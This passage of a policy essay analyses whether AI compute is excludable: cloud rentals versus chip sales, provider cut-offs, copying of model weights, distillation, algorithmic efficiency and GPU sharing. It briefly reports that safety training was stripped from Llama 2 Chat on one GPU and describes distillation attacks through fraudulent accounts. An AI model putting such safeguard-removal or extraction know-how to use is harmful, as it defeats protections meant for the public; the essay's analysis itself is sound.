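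CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* gave BIS further reasons for restraint. It said restrictions would reduce US visibility into Chinese AI development and push customers towards foreign substitutes. CSET also thought that few Chinese organisations were seeking restricted chips through American providers. That may have been true at the time, but it is no longer safe to assume, because Chinese companies now use about a million H100-equivalents abroad.

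Heim and Egan (2023) made the case for this view in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to BIS. They compared what a government can control after a chip is sold with what it can control while the chip is rented.

| What a government may want to control | Sold chip | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries get it | Only the first destination | Yes, if the provider checks who the user is |
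| Who uses it | Only at the point of sale | Yes, through repeated checks on customers |
| What they use it for | No | Partly, because the provider sees how much they use |
| Whether they can continue | No | Yes, at any time |

The entry on purpose is the weakest. The amount of compute a customer uses indicates how large its project is, but a drug company and a weapons laboratory could use the same amount. The "no" entries for sold chips are also slightly too absolute, as Heim and Egan acknowledge, because governments can punish a buyer who breaks the rules and chipmakers may eventually build limits into the chips.

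Heim and Egan concluded that the United States should stop blacklisted organisations from renting large amounts of compute but leave other Chinese customers alone for now. If AI models turned out to be dangerous, the government could quickly cut off a whole country. They thought waiting was safe because American developers would build the next generation of models first, and an executive order required those developers to report their safety tests to the government.

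Both reasons for waiting are weaker now. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and IFP estimates that the US lead in models is only about six and a half months. If a government waits for a danger to appear in an American model, it may have half a year to recognise the danger, decide what to do and get providers to act.

RAND adds that each rental renewal is a chance to negotiate, whereas customers replace chips only every three or four years. This advantage depends on how long the rentals last. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new compute in contracts of five to seven years. Renewals would then come less often than new chip purchases. The provider's leverage over those customers comes from being able to end the contract early, which is more drastic than declining to renew it.

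Tan also describes an intelligence benefit. American law lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from US cloud companies, so Chinese customers on those clouds might reveal something about their progress. But Tan suspects that Chinese companies mostly rent in third countries for this reason.

### What a provider can switch off

A provider controls its chips in several ways, and "cutting off" a customer can mean using any of them. Management software starts and stops the machines, and a job scheduler decides which job runs on which chips and when.

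| Layer | What the provider can do | What happens to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Switch off the servers | All work stops, and unsaved work is lost |
| Network | Block the connection | Jobs may keep running, but the customer can't direct them or collect the results |
| Management software | Stop or delete the customer's machines | Work stops, and someone else can soon use the chips |
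| Job scheduler | Cancel the customer's jobs | Work stops, but the customer may still be able to copy its files |
| Login credentials | Disable accounts and keys | New logins fail, but jobs already running may continue |
| Contract | End the agreement | Nothing, until the provider acts at another layer |

Switching off the power is the surest way to stop a customer's work, but it may also shut down other customers' servers on the same supply. Disabling the customer's login affects nobody else, but a training run could continue for days. To stop the work immediately, the provider must also stop the machines.

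The kind of rental determines how many of these layers the provider controls. An ordinary cloud company controls all six. A customer that leases whole servers often runs its own management software and scheduler on them, so the provider controls only the building, the network and the contract. In co-location, a data centre supplies space, power and cooling for servers the customer owns. The data centre can still turn off the electricity, but the customer can move the chips to another building. For purposes of exclusion, co-location is therefore much closer to buying chips than to renting them.

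The contract layer can slow down all the others. A provider that breaks a five-year agreement because it changed its mind may owe damages, though a government order will often excuse the breach. Orders can also come with notice. The US rule of November 2026 gives existing arrangements 90 days, as long as the entire training run in the earlier example.

If the provider cuts off access, the customer keeps whatever it has already copied out, including finished weights and half-trained models. Developers save their progress regularly during training, so if a run on 1,000 chips saves every hour, a sudden cut-off destroys at most 1,000 chip-hours of work. Resuming the run requires a larger file than the weights alone, because the training program also stores running averages for every parameter. With a common method, the file takes up about 14 bytes per parameter, or 7 terabytes for a model with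 500 billion parameters, and would take about an hour and a half to send over a 10-gigabit link. The customer would still need other chips to continue training.

### What a cut-off recovers

An example shows what the provider gets back. Suppose 1,000 chips last five years each, so they can supply 5,000 chip-years of work, and a government decides after six months that the customer should not have them.

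| | Customer bought the chips | Customer rented the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-years used by the customer | 500 | 500 |
| Chip-years the customer can still use | 4,500 | 0 |
| Chip-years the provider can rent to others | 0 | 4,500 |

Someone who rents a chip for six months gets a tenth of the chip-time that a buyer gets over five years. That fraction somewhat understates the renter's share of the value, because newer chips overtake older ones and early chip-years are worth more. If the value of a chip-year halves every two years, the first six months supply about 19% of the five-year value. The provider still recovers most of the value when the rental ends.

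Whether that is enough depends on what the customer wanted to do. At the speed assumed earlier, a GPT-4-scale training run takes about 2,500 chip-years. A customer with 1,000 chips would need two and a half years, so a cut-off after six months would stop the run. A customer with 10,000 chips would finish in about three months, before the cut-off. Revocation is therefore much better at stopping long, steady use, such as answering the public's questions, than a short, intense project.

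### Cut-offs so far

Providers have cut off customers for political and legal reasons, but few known cases involve AI chips.

| Date | Provider and customer | What the provider withheld | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Microsoft and Nayara Energy | Office software, including email | Microsoft restored it within days |
| September 2025 | Microsoft and an Israeli military unit | Cloud storage and AI services | The unit had apparently already moved its data |
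| November 2026 | Oracle and Tencent | About 100,000 AI chips | Oracle cancelled the lease |

Nayara Energy is an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended services to Nayara after the European Union imposed sanctions on the refiner, and restored them after Nayara went to court in Delhi. The case did not involve AI chips, but it shows how quickly a provider can withdraw a service its customer uses every day, and that a cut-off is reversible.

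The Israeli case began on 6 August 2025, when the Guardian reported that a military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In September, Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services because Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft relied on its own business records, including records of the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands, and did not read the unit's files.

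This partly confirms Heim and Egan's point that ordinary billing information can support enforcement. But Microsoft opened its review only because of the Guardian's reporting, and Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources knew things that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented the company from finding out. The delay mattered because the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, which summarises the Guardian's reporting. The unit reportedly planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. The AI services ran on Microsoft's chips, but Smith's message does not mention any rental of the chips themselves.

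Of the three decisions, only Oracle's was directly about AI chips. It ended the 100,000-GPU Tencent lease described in the previous section. Stan (2026) reports in *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* that Oracle acted after pressure from the Trump administration. This was before the November rule, so officials got what they wanted from an American provider without a new regulation.

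It is less clear whether Tencent already had access to the chips when Oracle cancelled the lease. TechNode's *Oracle reportedly cancels $7 billion Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure* (2026) describes a five-year agreement, while Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026) calls the deal "proposed". A commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu says that Oracle cancelled about five weeks after signing and that Tencent had reportedly paid $2.1 billion in advance. If all the chips had been running for those five weeks, Tencent would have had about 9,600 chip-years of computing, enough for several GPT-4-scale training runs. If the lease hadn't started, Tencent got no computing time, and Oracle refused a new customer rather than revoking an existing customer's access.

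### People who use chips without permission

A holder can shut out intruders once it notices them, as Sastry and colleagues claim, but noticing can take a while. In 2018, the security company RedLock discovered that intruders were using Tesla's account on Amazon's cloud to mine cryptocurrency. Tesla had not noticed the intrusion itself, but it closed the gap within hours of hearing about it from RedLock.

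Expelling intruders can also mean locking out everyone else for a time. In May 2020, intruders used stolen logins to get into several European supercomputers. The operators of ARCHER, Britain's national research supercomputer in Edinburgh, closed it to all users for more than a week while they replaced passwords and keys. Neither case is known to have involved AI chips, but stolen logins work in much the same way whatever processor a machine uses.

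Rivalry makes this kind of theft easier to detect than the theft of a file, because an intruder who uses 1,000 chips delays other people's jobs or adds to somebody's bill. Intruders who use only a few chips in a half-empty data centre are much harder to notice. Intruders also keep whatever they computed before the operator expelled them.

A customer can also let someone else use its account. RAND argues that cloud access makes it "significantly harder" to pass compute on to unauthorised users than selling chips does. The provider always knows where its chips are, so this is right about the hardware. It is less clearly right about who uses the chips, because the provider may know only the name on the account. The case for renting therefore depends heavily on how well providers check that name.

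### Who has the control

Even if the provider can refuse a customer, a government that wants it to refuse may have no authority over it. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) distinguish three points at which a state can control compute: the territory where the data centre stands, the provider that runs it, and the vendor of its chips. The data centre, the provider and the vendor can each be based in a different country.

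CSET's second post on the subject considers a French company that runs a data centre in Indonesia and rents chips to a Chinese customer. Indonesia controls the territory and France has authority over the company. CSET concluded in 2023 that the United States could do nothing about the rental unless an American took part in selling it, even if the chips were American. CSET's first post considers a Chinese company's data centre in Virginia. The US government could send officials to the building, but the provider would be unlikely to help exclude Chinese customers.

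The US government has since extended its reach through the third point of control, the chips. The Department of Commerce's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, covers data centres "wherever located" if they use advanced chips subject to US export rules. Those that keep serving Chinese companies without the required licence will "face future export restrictions", so the French provider now has to consider US policy, at least if it hopes to buy more chips.

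Chip sellers have gone further than the rule requires. The rule applies only above 12 million TPP, a measure of total chip performance (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). But sellers of Nvidia chips have reportedly told "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, that they will supply nothing if *any* capacity goes to Chinese firms (Stan, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, 2026). Nvidia was reportedly also behind the suspension of server deliveries to Southeast Asia (Morales, *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, 2026).

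Nvidia may have wanted a say in rentals even before the rule. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* covers a claim from August 2026 that Nvidia had told cloud companies to lease its GPUs only to customers it approved. A vendor with that power could influence who uses chips it has already sold, but only by threatening to withhold the next delivery. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, so pressure on providers and vendors evidently affects a lot of rentals.

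Most governments have much less control than Washington. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of public cloud GPUs, which found that a few countries host most of the advanced capacity. The census divides the world into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity. A company in a Compute Desert has to rent from abroad, and its government doesn't control the territory where the chips are or, in most cases, the provider or the vendor.

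### Dependence on the provider

Customers have to plan for the risk that the provider will refuse to serve them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty over AI as the ability to design, run and control AI systems without relying excessively on outsiders. By that standard, a company that rents all its chips has very little sovereignty, even if it owns its models and data.

Analysts disagree about whether dependence makes the threat of a cut-off more or less useful. Egan and Heim wrote in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that easy access to American compute makes developers more reliant on American software and less inclined to build alternatives. Hsu, by contrast, writes in *Trump's H200 Chip Shift Exposes Real Battleground* that Chinese companies regard long-term systems built on American hardware as a serious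 risk, because they have been through several rounds of export controls and know that access can end abruptly.

Tan's version of this problem is that Washington can cut off access "only once". That is too strong if it means that a provider can't restore access and then withdraw it again, as Microsoft could with Nayara. It is more convincing as a claim about customers, who will try to avoid being cut off a second time. Alibaba already designs its own AI chips, and its chief executive called the newest one the most powerful in China (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

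But refusing to rent to Chinese companies from the start would also have given them a reason to develop their own chips, and sooner. The argument for renting first and cutting off access later is that customers put off some of that work while they can rent. Nobody has measured how much Chinese companies put off. The delay may have been small, because they were buying domestic chips throughout and Beijing was pressing them to buy more.

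## The view that controlling chips misses what can be copied

Oracle could cancel Tencent's lease and keep its 100,000 chips, but a provider can't take back a model that a customer has already trained. Sceptics of chip controls think this matters more than anything a provider can switch off. Their argument has four steps:

1. Compute is rival while a developer uses it. During a training run, nobody else can have the same operations.
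2. The run turns those operations into a file of weights.
3. The weights are not rival, and anyone who has the file can copy it in minutes.
4. Exclusion after training therefore recovers nothing of the model.

All of this is hard to dispute as long as the last step applies only to the model, because the provider does get its chips back.

New developers can avoid much of the cost of a full training run by starting from published weights, training on another model's answers, or using better algorithms. The argument would be less troubling if every new developer had to bear the full cost, because withholding chips would then stop everyone who hadn't yet trained a model.

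### Published weights

The cheapest way to get a trained model is to download one. Alibaba publishes weights for many of its Qwen models and DeepSeek has published those of R1, so people can run them without renting a training cluster. If the Institute for Progress is right about the size of the US lead, and a Chinese developer publishes the weights of its best model, anyone can download a model little more than half a year behind the best American ones.

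Someone who downloads a model can also train it further. Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining) and then have it practise tasks, reinforcing whatever succeeds (reinforcement learning). In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American company Anthropic, published figures for the pretraining loss of its Claude models. This loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability rose from 130 to about 140. Someone who downloads a pretrained model may therefore be able to improve it considerably without paying for pretraining, though they would still need chips for the reinforcement learning.

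### Training on another model's answers

Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. They can also distil a competitor's model without seeing its weights, because they need only its answers.

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) extended the accusation to six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and believe it has significantly shortened development times and lowered training costs.

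A rough calculation shows why distillation needs so few chips. Suppose that each of the 16 million exchanges contains 1,000 tokens, which makes 16 billion tokens in all. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training a 500-billion-parameter model on all of them takes

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.6 \times 10^{10}) \approx 5 \times 10^{22}$$

operations. A thousand H100s could do this in about a day and a half. A GPT-4-scale training run takes roughly 600 times as much.

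But the calculation leaves out the pretrained model that the developer starts with, which the developer must either train or download. American officials accuse Moonshot of both distilling American models and training on a large cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand. It would hardly have needed the cluster if distillation were a full substitute for chips. Nobody has published a good measure of how much distillation contributes. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

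The owner of the stronger model can also refuse to answer. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. A 90% cut leaves ten times as much data as a 99% cut. If the result holds up, answers are much more excludable than the February figures suggest, although Anthropic can't recover answers that distillers already have.

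### Better algorithms

Kaplan's article also contains the best recent evidence for the sceptics. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding $10^{26}$ operations.

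At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, about 32,000 chips could perform $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days. That is a large cluster, but it is well under 1% of the world's AI chips. It is also within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 chips that Koopmanschap and Barten thought a determined owner might be able to hide.

The number of chips needed for the same result also falls each year, though estimates of the rate vary a lot. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many standard tests on a single scale to compare models that never took the same test. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Earlier estimates were lower, such as the threefold one that Scher and Thiergart cite.

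*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found slower progress. Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. But their largest runs took only $10^{19}$ operations, about seven hours on one H100, and they tested only pretraining with published methods. The leading companies have probably gained more.

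The table shows how many H100s a developer would need, working for 90 days, to match a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold (close to Patel and Han) | 32,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| Threefold (cited by Scher and Thiergart) | 32,000 | 10,700 | 3,600 |
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 32,000 | 5,300 | 890 |

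The table assumes that everyone benefits equally from a new algorithm, which is probably wrong. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a design called mixture of experts makes a run of $10^{20}$ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of $10^{25}$ operations 4 times as efficient. A developer with 3,200 H100s could complete the larger run in 90 days and get the fourfold gain, while someone with a handful of chips would benefit less.

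Kaplan's disclosure quickly worried people who had hoped to control AI through its chips. A user of LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, called it "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that depend on verifying compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN, 2026). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure covered only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. Nesov guessed that one of them, Fable 5, might have taken $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. If so, a threefold improvement in efficiency would reduce the compute needed for a model of the same level only to $10^{26}$. These figures are guesses, but Nesov is right that "most" allows for exceptions, which matters if only the strongest models have the dangerous capabilities.

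The disclosure is a more immediate problem for laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate. 机器之心 notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at $10^{26}$ operations, and that Anthropic has been asking for $10^{25}$ since June 2026. At a sixfold yearly gain, developers would get from the higher figure to the lower one in about 15 months.

### Training across many sites

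Spreading a training run over several data centres makes the chips harder to find and cut off, though it doesn't reduce the number needed. Scher and Thiergart's example of 20 sites with 5,000 chips each depends on how well developers can split training across sites.

The main obstacle is communication. Chips that train a model together work on different pieces of data and must regularly combine their corrections to the weights. For a model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes per correction, each site would have to send a terabyte every time. That takes 800 seconds over a 10-gigabit link, which is tolerable every few hours but far too slow if the sites must do it every few seconds. Developers have therefore looked for methods that combine the corrections less often. By late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect had used one to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112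 H100s across three continents. The run was far smaller than one using 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, but it showed that the basic approach works.

Scher and Thiergart suggest using the same obstacle. An inspector could, for example, allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips and only very slow ones to everything outside it. The group could still run a model that answers questions, because an answer of 1,000 tokens is only a few kilobytes, but it could not efficiently exchange terabytes of corrections with other groups. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. But it would require physical access to the chips, so it can't help with a site that inspectors don't know about.

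### What weights need before they are any use

Defenders of chip controls reply that weights are useless until somebody loads them onto chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 H100s just to hold its weights. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need 70. Developers can shrink a model by storing its parameters less precisely. Going from two bytes per parameter to half a byte would let the one-terabyte model fit on four chips, usually with some loss of quality.

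Thirteen chips are too many for most individuals, but a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group could easily get them. The memory requirement is therefore a weak barrier to having a working copy. Using the model on a large scale takes far more chips.

Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token it produces, or $10^{12}$ per token for this one if every parameter is active. If 100 million people each receive 10,000 tokens a day, the service needs $10^{24}$ operations a day, or $3 \times 10^{25}$ a month, as much as a GPT-4-scale training run. Someone who copied the weights would avoid the training run but would need that much compute every month to serve that many people.

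AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, use even more. An agent that produces 50 tokens a second around the clock gets through 4.3 million tokens a day, about the same as 430 of those people use. Someone who steals or downloads a model can in principle copy it without limit, but can run only as many agents as the available chips allow.

Research is also expensive. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it to run experiments, generate training data and do reinforcement learning. The final training run uses only part of a company's compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public track how companies divide up the rest.

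Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}.$$

Under this formula, a developer with the same researchers and a tenth of the compute makes progress about 35% as fast. To match the faster pace, it would need 6.6 times as much research labour. AI agents could supply that labour, but they need chips too. The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on them. The research organisation METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after allowing for growth in the company's research compute, and takes this as a reason to restrict such compute.

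The sceptic has a good answer to part of this. Experiments produce algorithms, which others can copy just as they can copy weights. A follower that learns an algorithm doesn't have to repeat the thousands of failed experiments behind it. The need to run these experiments therefore holds back the leader, but holds back followers only as long as the leader keeps its methods secret.

### Private weights and the rule of November 2026

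Weights that a developer keeps to itself are excludable too. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, less than three weeks later, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The withdrawal was possible because customers had received only the models' answers, not their weights. If Anthropic had published the weights, the government could still have ordered it to stop offering the service, but everyone who had downloaded them could have kept using the models.

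For this reason, even people who want to track chips want to protect weights. Scher and Thiergart propose using strong security to keep a model's weights from leaving a data centre, and monitoring that data centre closely. Inspectors would then know where every copy runs.

US export rules, by contrast, have moved away from controlling model weights. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's AI Diffusion Rule created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models. According to a law-firm note on JD Supra, it covered unpublished weights of models trained with $10^{26}$ or more operations and imposed a worldwide licence requirement on them. The November 2026 rule removed this classification and added the new controls on remote access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster.

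The Department of Commerce presents the removal as a formality. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, and had never enforced it. Morrison Foerster adds that industry and US allies had protested against the rule, though its account covers the rule as a whole and not the part about weights specifically. The department gives a much fuller reason for controlling compute: foreign companies could use it to train *and run* models that support military and intelligence work. The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is about chips and servers and doesn't mention weights.

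US export rules now focus on making and running models, and no longer have a separate category for the trained model's weights. A sceptic would say these priorities are backwards, because a developer can copy weights in minutes but can't copy chips.

But 4E091 would have done less than its name suggests. It didn't cover published weights, and its threshold would have excluded most of the Claude models released in 2026. A licence requirement also does little to stop thieves, because it mainly restrains companies that apply for licences. BIS never enforced 4E091, so the withdrawal in June cannot have depended on it, and the government evidently has other ways to control a private model. A control on running models at least remains useful after a copy has leaked, because whoever has the copy still needs chips.

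### Uses that chips still limit

How useful a copy is depends on what its holder wants to do with it. The figures below assume the same one-terabyte model and H100s averaging 40% of their peak speed. Services that respond to users usually run at a lower percentage, so the figures for agents and for the public are minimums.

| What someone does with the weights | H100s needed | Does a shortage of chips limit it? |
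|---|---|---|
| Lets a small group ask it questions | At least 13 | Barely |
| Runs 100,000 agents around the clock | About 12,500 | Yes |
| Serves 100 million people | About 29,000 | Yes |

Making small changes to a model belongs with the first row. Removing the safety training from Llama 2 Chat took a single GPU, and a larger model would take more chips, but far fewer than a training cluster has. Developing a better model belongs with the other two rows because it takes experiments as well as a training run.

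The need for chips therefore still limits a company that wants to replace thousands of workers with agents, a state that wants to run AI throughout its army, and a developer that wants to take the lead. It does very little to stop a few people who want a model's help with one attack. If a model could give them that help, a government would have to keep the model's weights from spreading.

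## How many users one chip can serve

Serving 100 million people with 29,000 H100s works out at about 3,400 people per chip. A chip serves only one user at a time when a customer rents the whole chip, which is still common. People often call chips rival for this reason, but the limit comes from how providers allocate chips, not from the hardware. Xing, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Efficient and Practical GPU Multitasking in the Era of LLM* that running one task per GPU is increasingly wasteful, and that GPUs now need to multitask as ordinary processors have done for decades.

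The number of users who can share a chip depends on what they want from it and which of its resources runs out first.

### What runs out

An H100 has three main limits. Its arithmetic units can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second on two-byte numbers. Its memory holds 80 gigabytes, and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between the memory and the arithmetic units, is 3.35 terabytes a second.

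Few programs reach a chip's limits on arithmetic, memory and bandwidth all at once. A program may fill the memory and leave the arithmetic units idle, or do the reverse. Newer chips are more likely to have spare arithmetic capacity, because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory and bandwidth. According to figures in *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (Schieffer, Shi and colleagues, 2026), Nvidia's B200 performs about 19 times as many operations a second as the V100, three generations earlier, but has only six times the memory and about seven times the bandwidth.

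### Ways to share a chip

With whole-chip rental, customers use a chip one at a time. The other methods let several people use it at the same time, or appear to.

With *time-slicing*, programs take turns using the whole chip, each for a short, fixed period. The chip does no useful work while it switches between them. Memory limits how many programs can take turns, because their data stays on the chip while they wait. Schieffer and colleagues found that each program took up about 600 megabytes of memory on an H100 before it had computed anything.

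Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs several programs at the same time on different arithmetic units. The programs still compete for memory bandwidth, and a fatal error in one stops the others running at that moment. For this reason, Schieffer and colleagues consider MPS unsuitable for sharing a chip among separate users.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), also from Nvidia, divides the hardware itself into as many as seven parts. Memory comes in eighths and arithmetic units in sevenths, and each part has its own path to its own memory (Nvidia, 2025). The fixed sizes waste some of the chip. On the H100 that Schieffer and colleagues tested, seven parts could use only 112 of the 132 blocks of arithmetic units. A provider also can't resize a part while a program is running on it.

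| Method | Users at the same time | How one user can affect another |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-chip rental | 1 | Barely |
| Time-slicing | 1, with rapid turns | Makes the others wait |
| Concurrent programs (MPS) | Up to 48 | Competes for memory bandwidth, and a crash can stop everyone |
| Hardware partitioning (MIG) | Up to 7 | Mainly through shared power and connections |
| Batching requests to one model | Often hundreds | Slows the others once the chip is full |

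The seven parts are also small, with only about 10 gigabytes of memory each on an 80-gigabyte H100. If customers want separate copies of a 30-gigabyte model, the provider can fit at most two, because the next size down from a 40-gigabyte part is 20 gigabytes, which is too small for a copy.

### What sharing costs

Sharing a chip usually gets more work out of it, but each user's work runs more slowly. Schieffer and colleagues ran seven copies of a program at once on an H100 and compared this with running them one after another on the whole chip. Their programs included scientific simulations, training a small language model, and answering questions with a larger one. On average, the chip did 1.4 times as much work per hour when it was shared. Each copy therefore ran at about a fifth of the speed it would have had alone. If sharing had gained nothing, each would have run at a seventh of that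 speed.

The gain varied a lot. FAISS, a program that searches databases, did 2.5 times as much work because a single copy left most of the chip idle. Qiskit, which simulates quantum computers, did slightly less. A single copy of Qiskit was already using nearly 90% of the memory bandwidth, although it used only about 60% of the chip's capacity for running calculations in parallel. Low use of one resource is therefore weak evidence that a chip has room for another user.

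Even hardware partitions are not completely separate. Nvidia's product page describes them as "fully isolated", but they all draw on the same power supply. In Schieffer and colleagues' tests, one copy of the training program drew 500 to 650 watts. Seven copies running in separate partitions went over the chip's 700-watt limit, so the chip periodically slowed down. *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) adds that partitions share the connection to the rest of the server and a cache for looking up memory addresses.

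Delays matter more than total output to someone waiting for an answer. In *Mosaic*, Strati, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran an image-recognition program alongside various less urgent jobs, using two existing scheduling methods. With some of these jobs, the time within which the chip finished 99% of image requests was up to 3.4 times as long as when the program ran alone. In another test, on a gaming GPU, they gave two calculations separate arithmetic units, but one still took 1.02 to 2.15 times as long as it did alone, depending on how heavily the other used the memory.

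Time-slicing is worst for very short tasks. In *Programmable GPU-Accelerated dApps for Real-Time Edge Inference and ISAC* (2025), a task on a chip that also processed radio signals took 36 microseconds under MPS and 41 under MIG, while time-slicing added a wait of about 500 microseconds. This delay is serious for radio equipment, but a person reading a chatbot's answer would not notice it.

In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) tested how well each method protects one user from another. They put two image-recognition programs on an A100, the H100's predecessor. One ran constantly at the fastest rate it could sustain alone, while the other gradually sped up. With mid-sized models, the first program missed the most deadlines under the chip's default sharing and almost none under MIG. With the largest models, it missed some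 even under MIG.

In this experiment, each of the six models was surprisingly fast on three sevenths of the chip, keeping 80 to 100% of its full-chip rate, so two users together could process 1.6 to 2 times as many images as one. But the programs handled one image at a time, which leaves much of an A100 idle. The largest model also lost no speed on three sevenths of the chip, while in a separate test in the same paper its speed rose in proportion to the size of its partition. Those results are hard to reconcile, so the real gain may be smaller.

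Better software can remove much of the delay. In *LithOS*, Coppock, Zhang and colleagues (2025) scheduled work in smaller pieces and cut the delay for the slowest requests 13-fold compared with MPS. In *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters*, Darzi, Bharadwaj and Balija (2025) resized partitions as demand changed and moved programs away from busy connections. Requests missed their time limits about 32% less often, and the chips did at most 5% less work in total.

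Strati and colleagues built a scheduler that predicts how much a less urgent job would slow an urgent one, and runs the less urgent job only when the urgent one can still meet its delay target. This kept delays below or very close to the target in all their tests. But the less urgent job sometimes had to wait so often that giving it a separate chip would have been cheaper, so the best club size in Buchanan's sense was one job per chip.

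### Many users of one model

Chatbots can share a chip far more efficiently, because their users all want the same model. A language model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Suppose that an H100 runs a 30-billion-parameter model with one byte per parameter. Reading the weights once takes

$$\frac{30 \text{ GB}}{3{,}350 \text{ GB per second}} \approx 8.96 \text{ milliseconds},$$

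so a single user gets at most about 112 tokens a second.

The arithmetic is much quicker. At two operations per parameter, a token takes $6 \times 10^{10}$ operations. An H100 can perform about $1.98 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second on one-byte numbers, twice its speed on two-byte numbers, so they take 0.03 milliseconds. With one user, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time because the data hasn't arrived.

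*Batching* puts that waiting time to use. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to everybody's request before moving on to the next weight. With $B$ users, producing one token for each of them takes as long as the slower of the two steps:

$$t = \max(8.96, \; 0.0303 \times B) \text{ milliseconds}.$$

The two steps take equally long at about 295 users.

| Users receiving answers | Tokens a second for each | Tokens a second in total |
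|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 112 |
| 10 | 112 | 1,120 |
| 100 | 112 | 11,200 |
| 295 | 112 | 33,000 |
| 590 | 56 | 33,000 |
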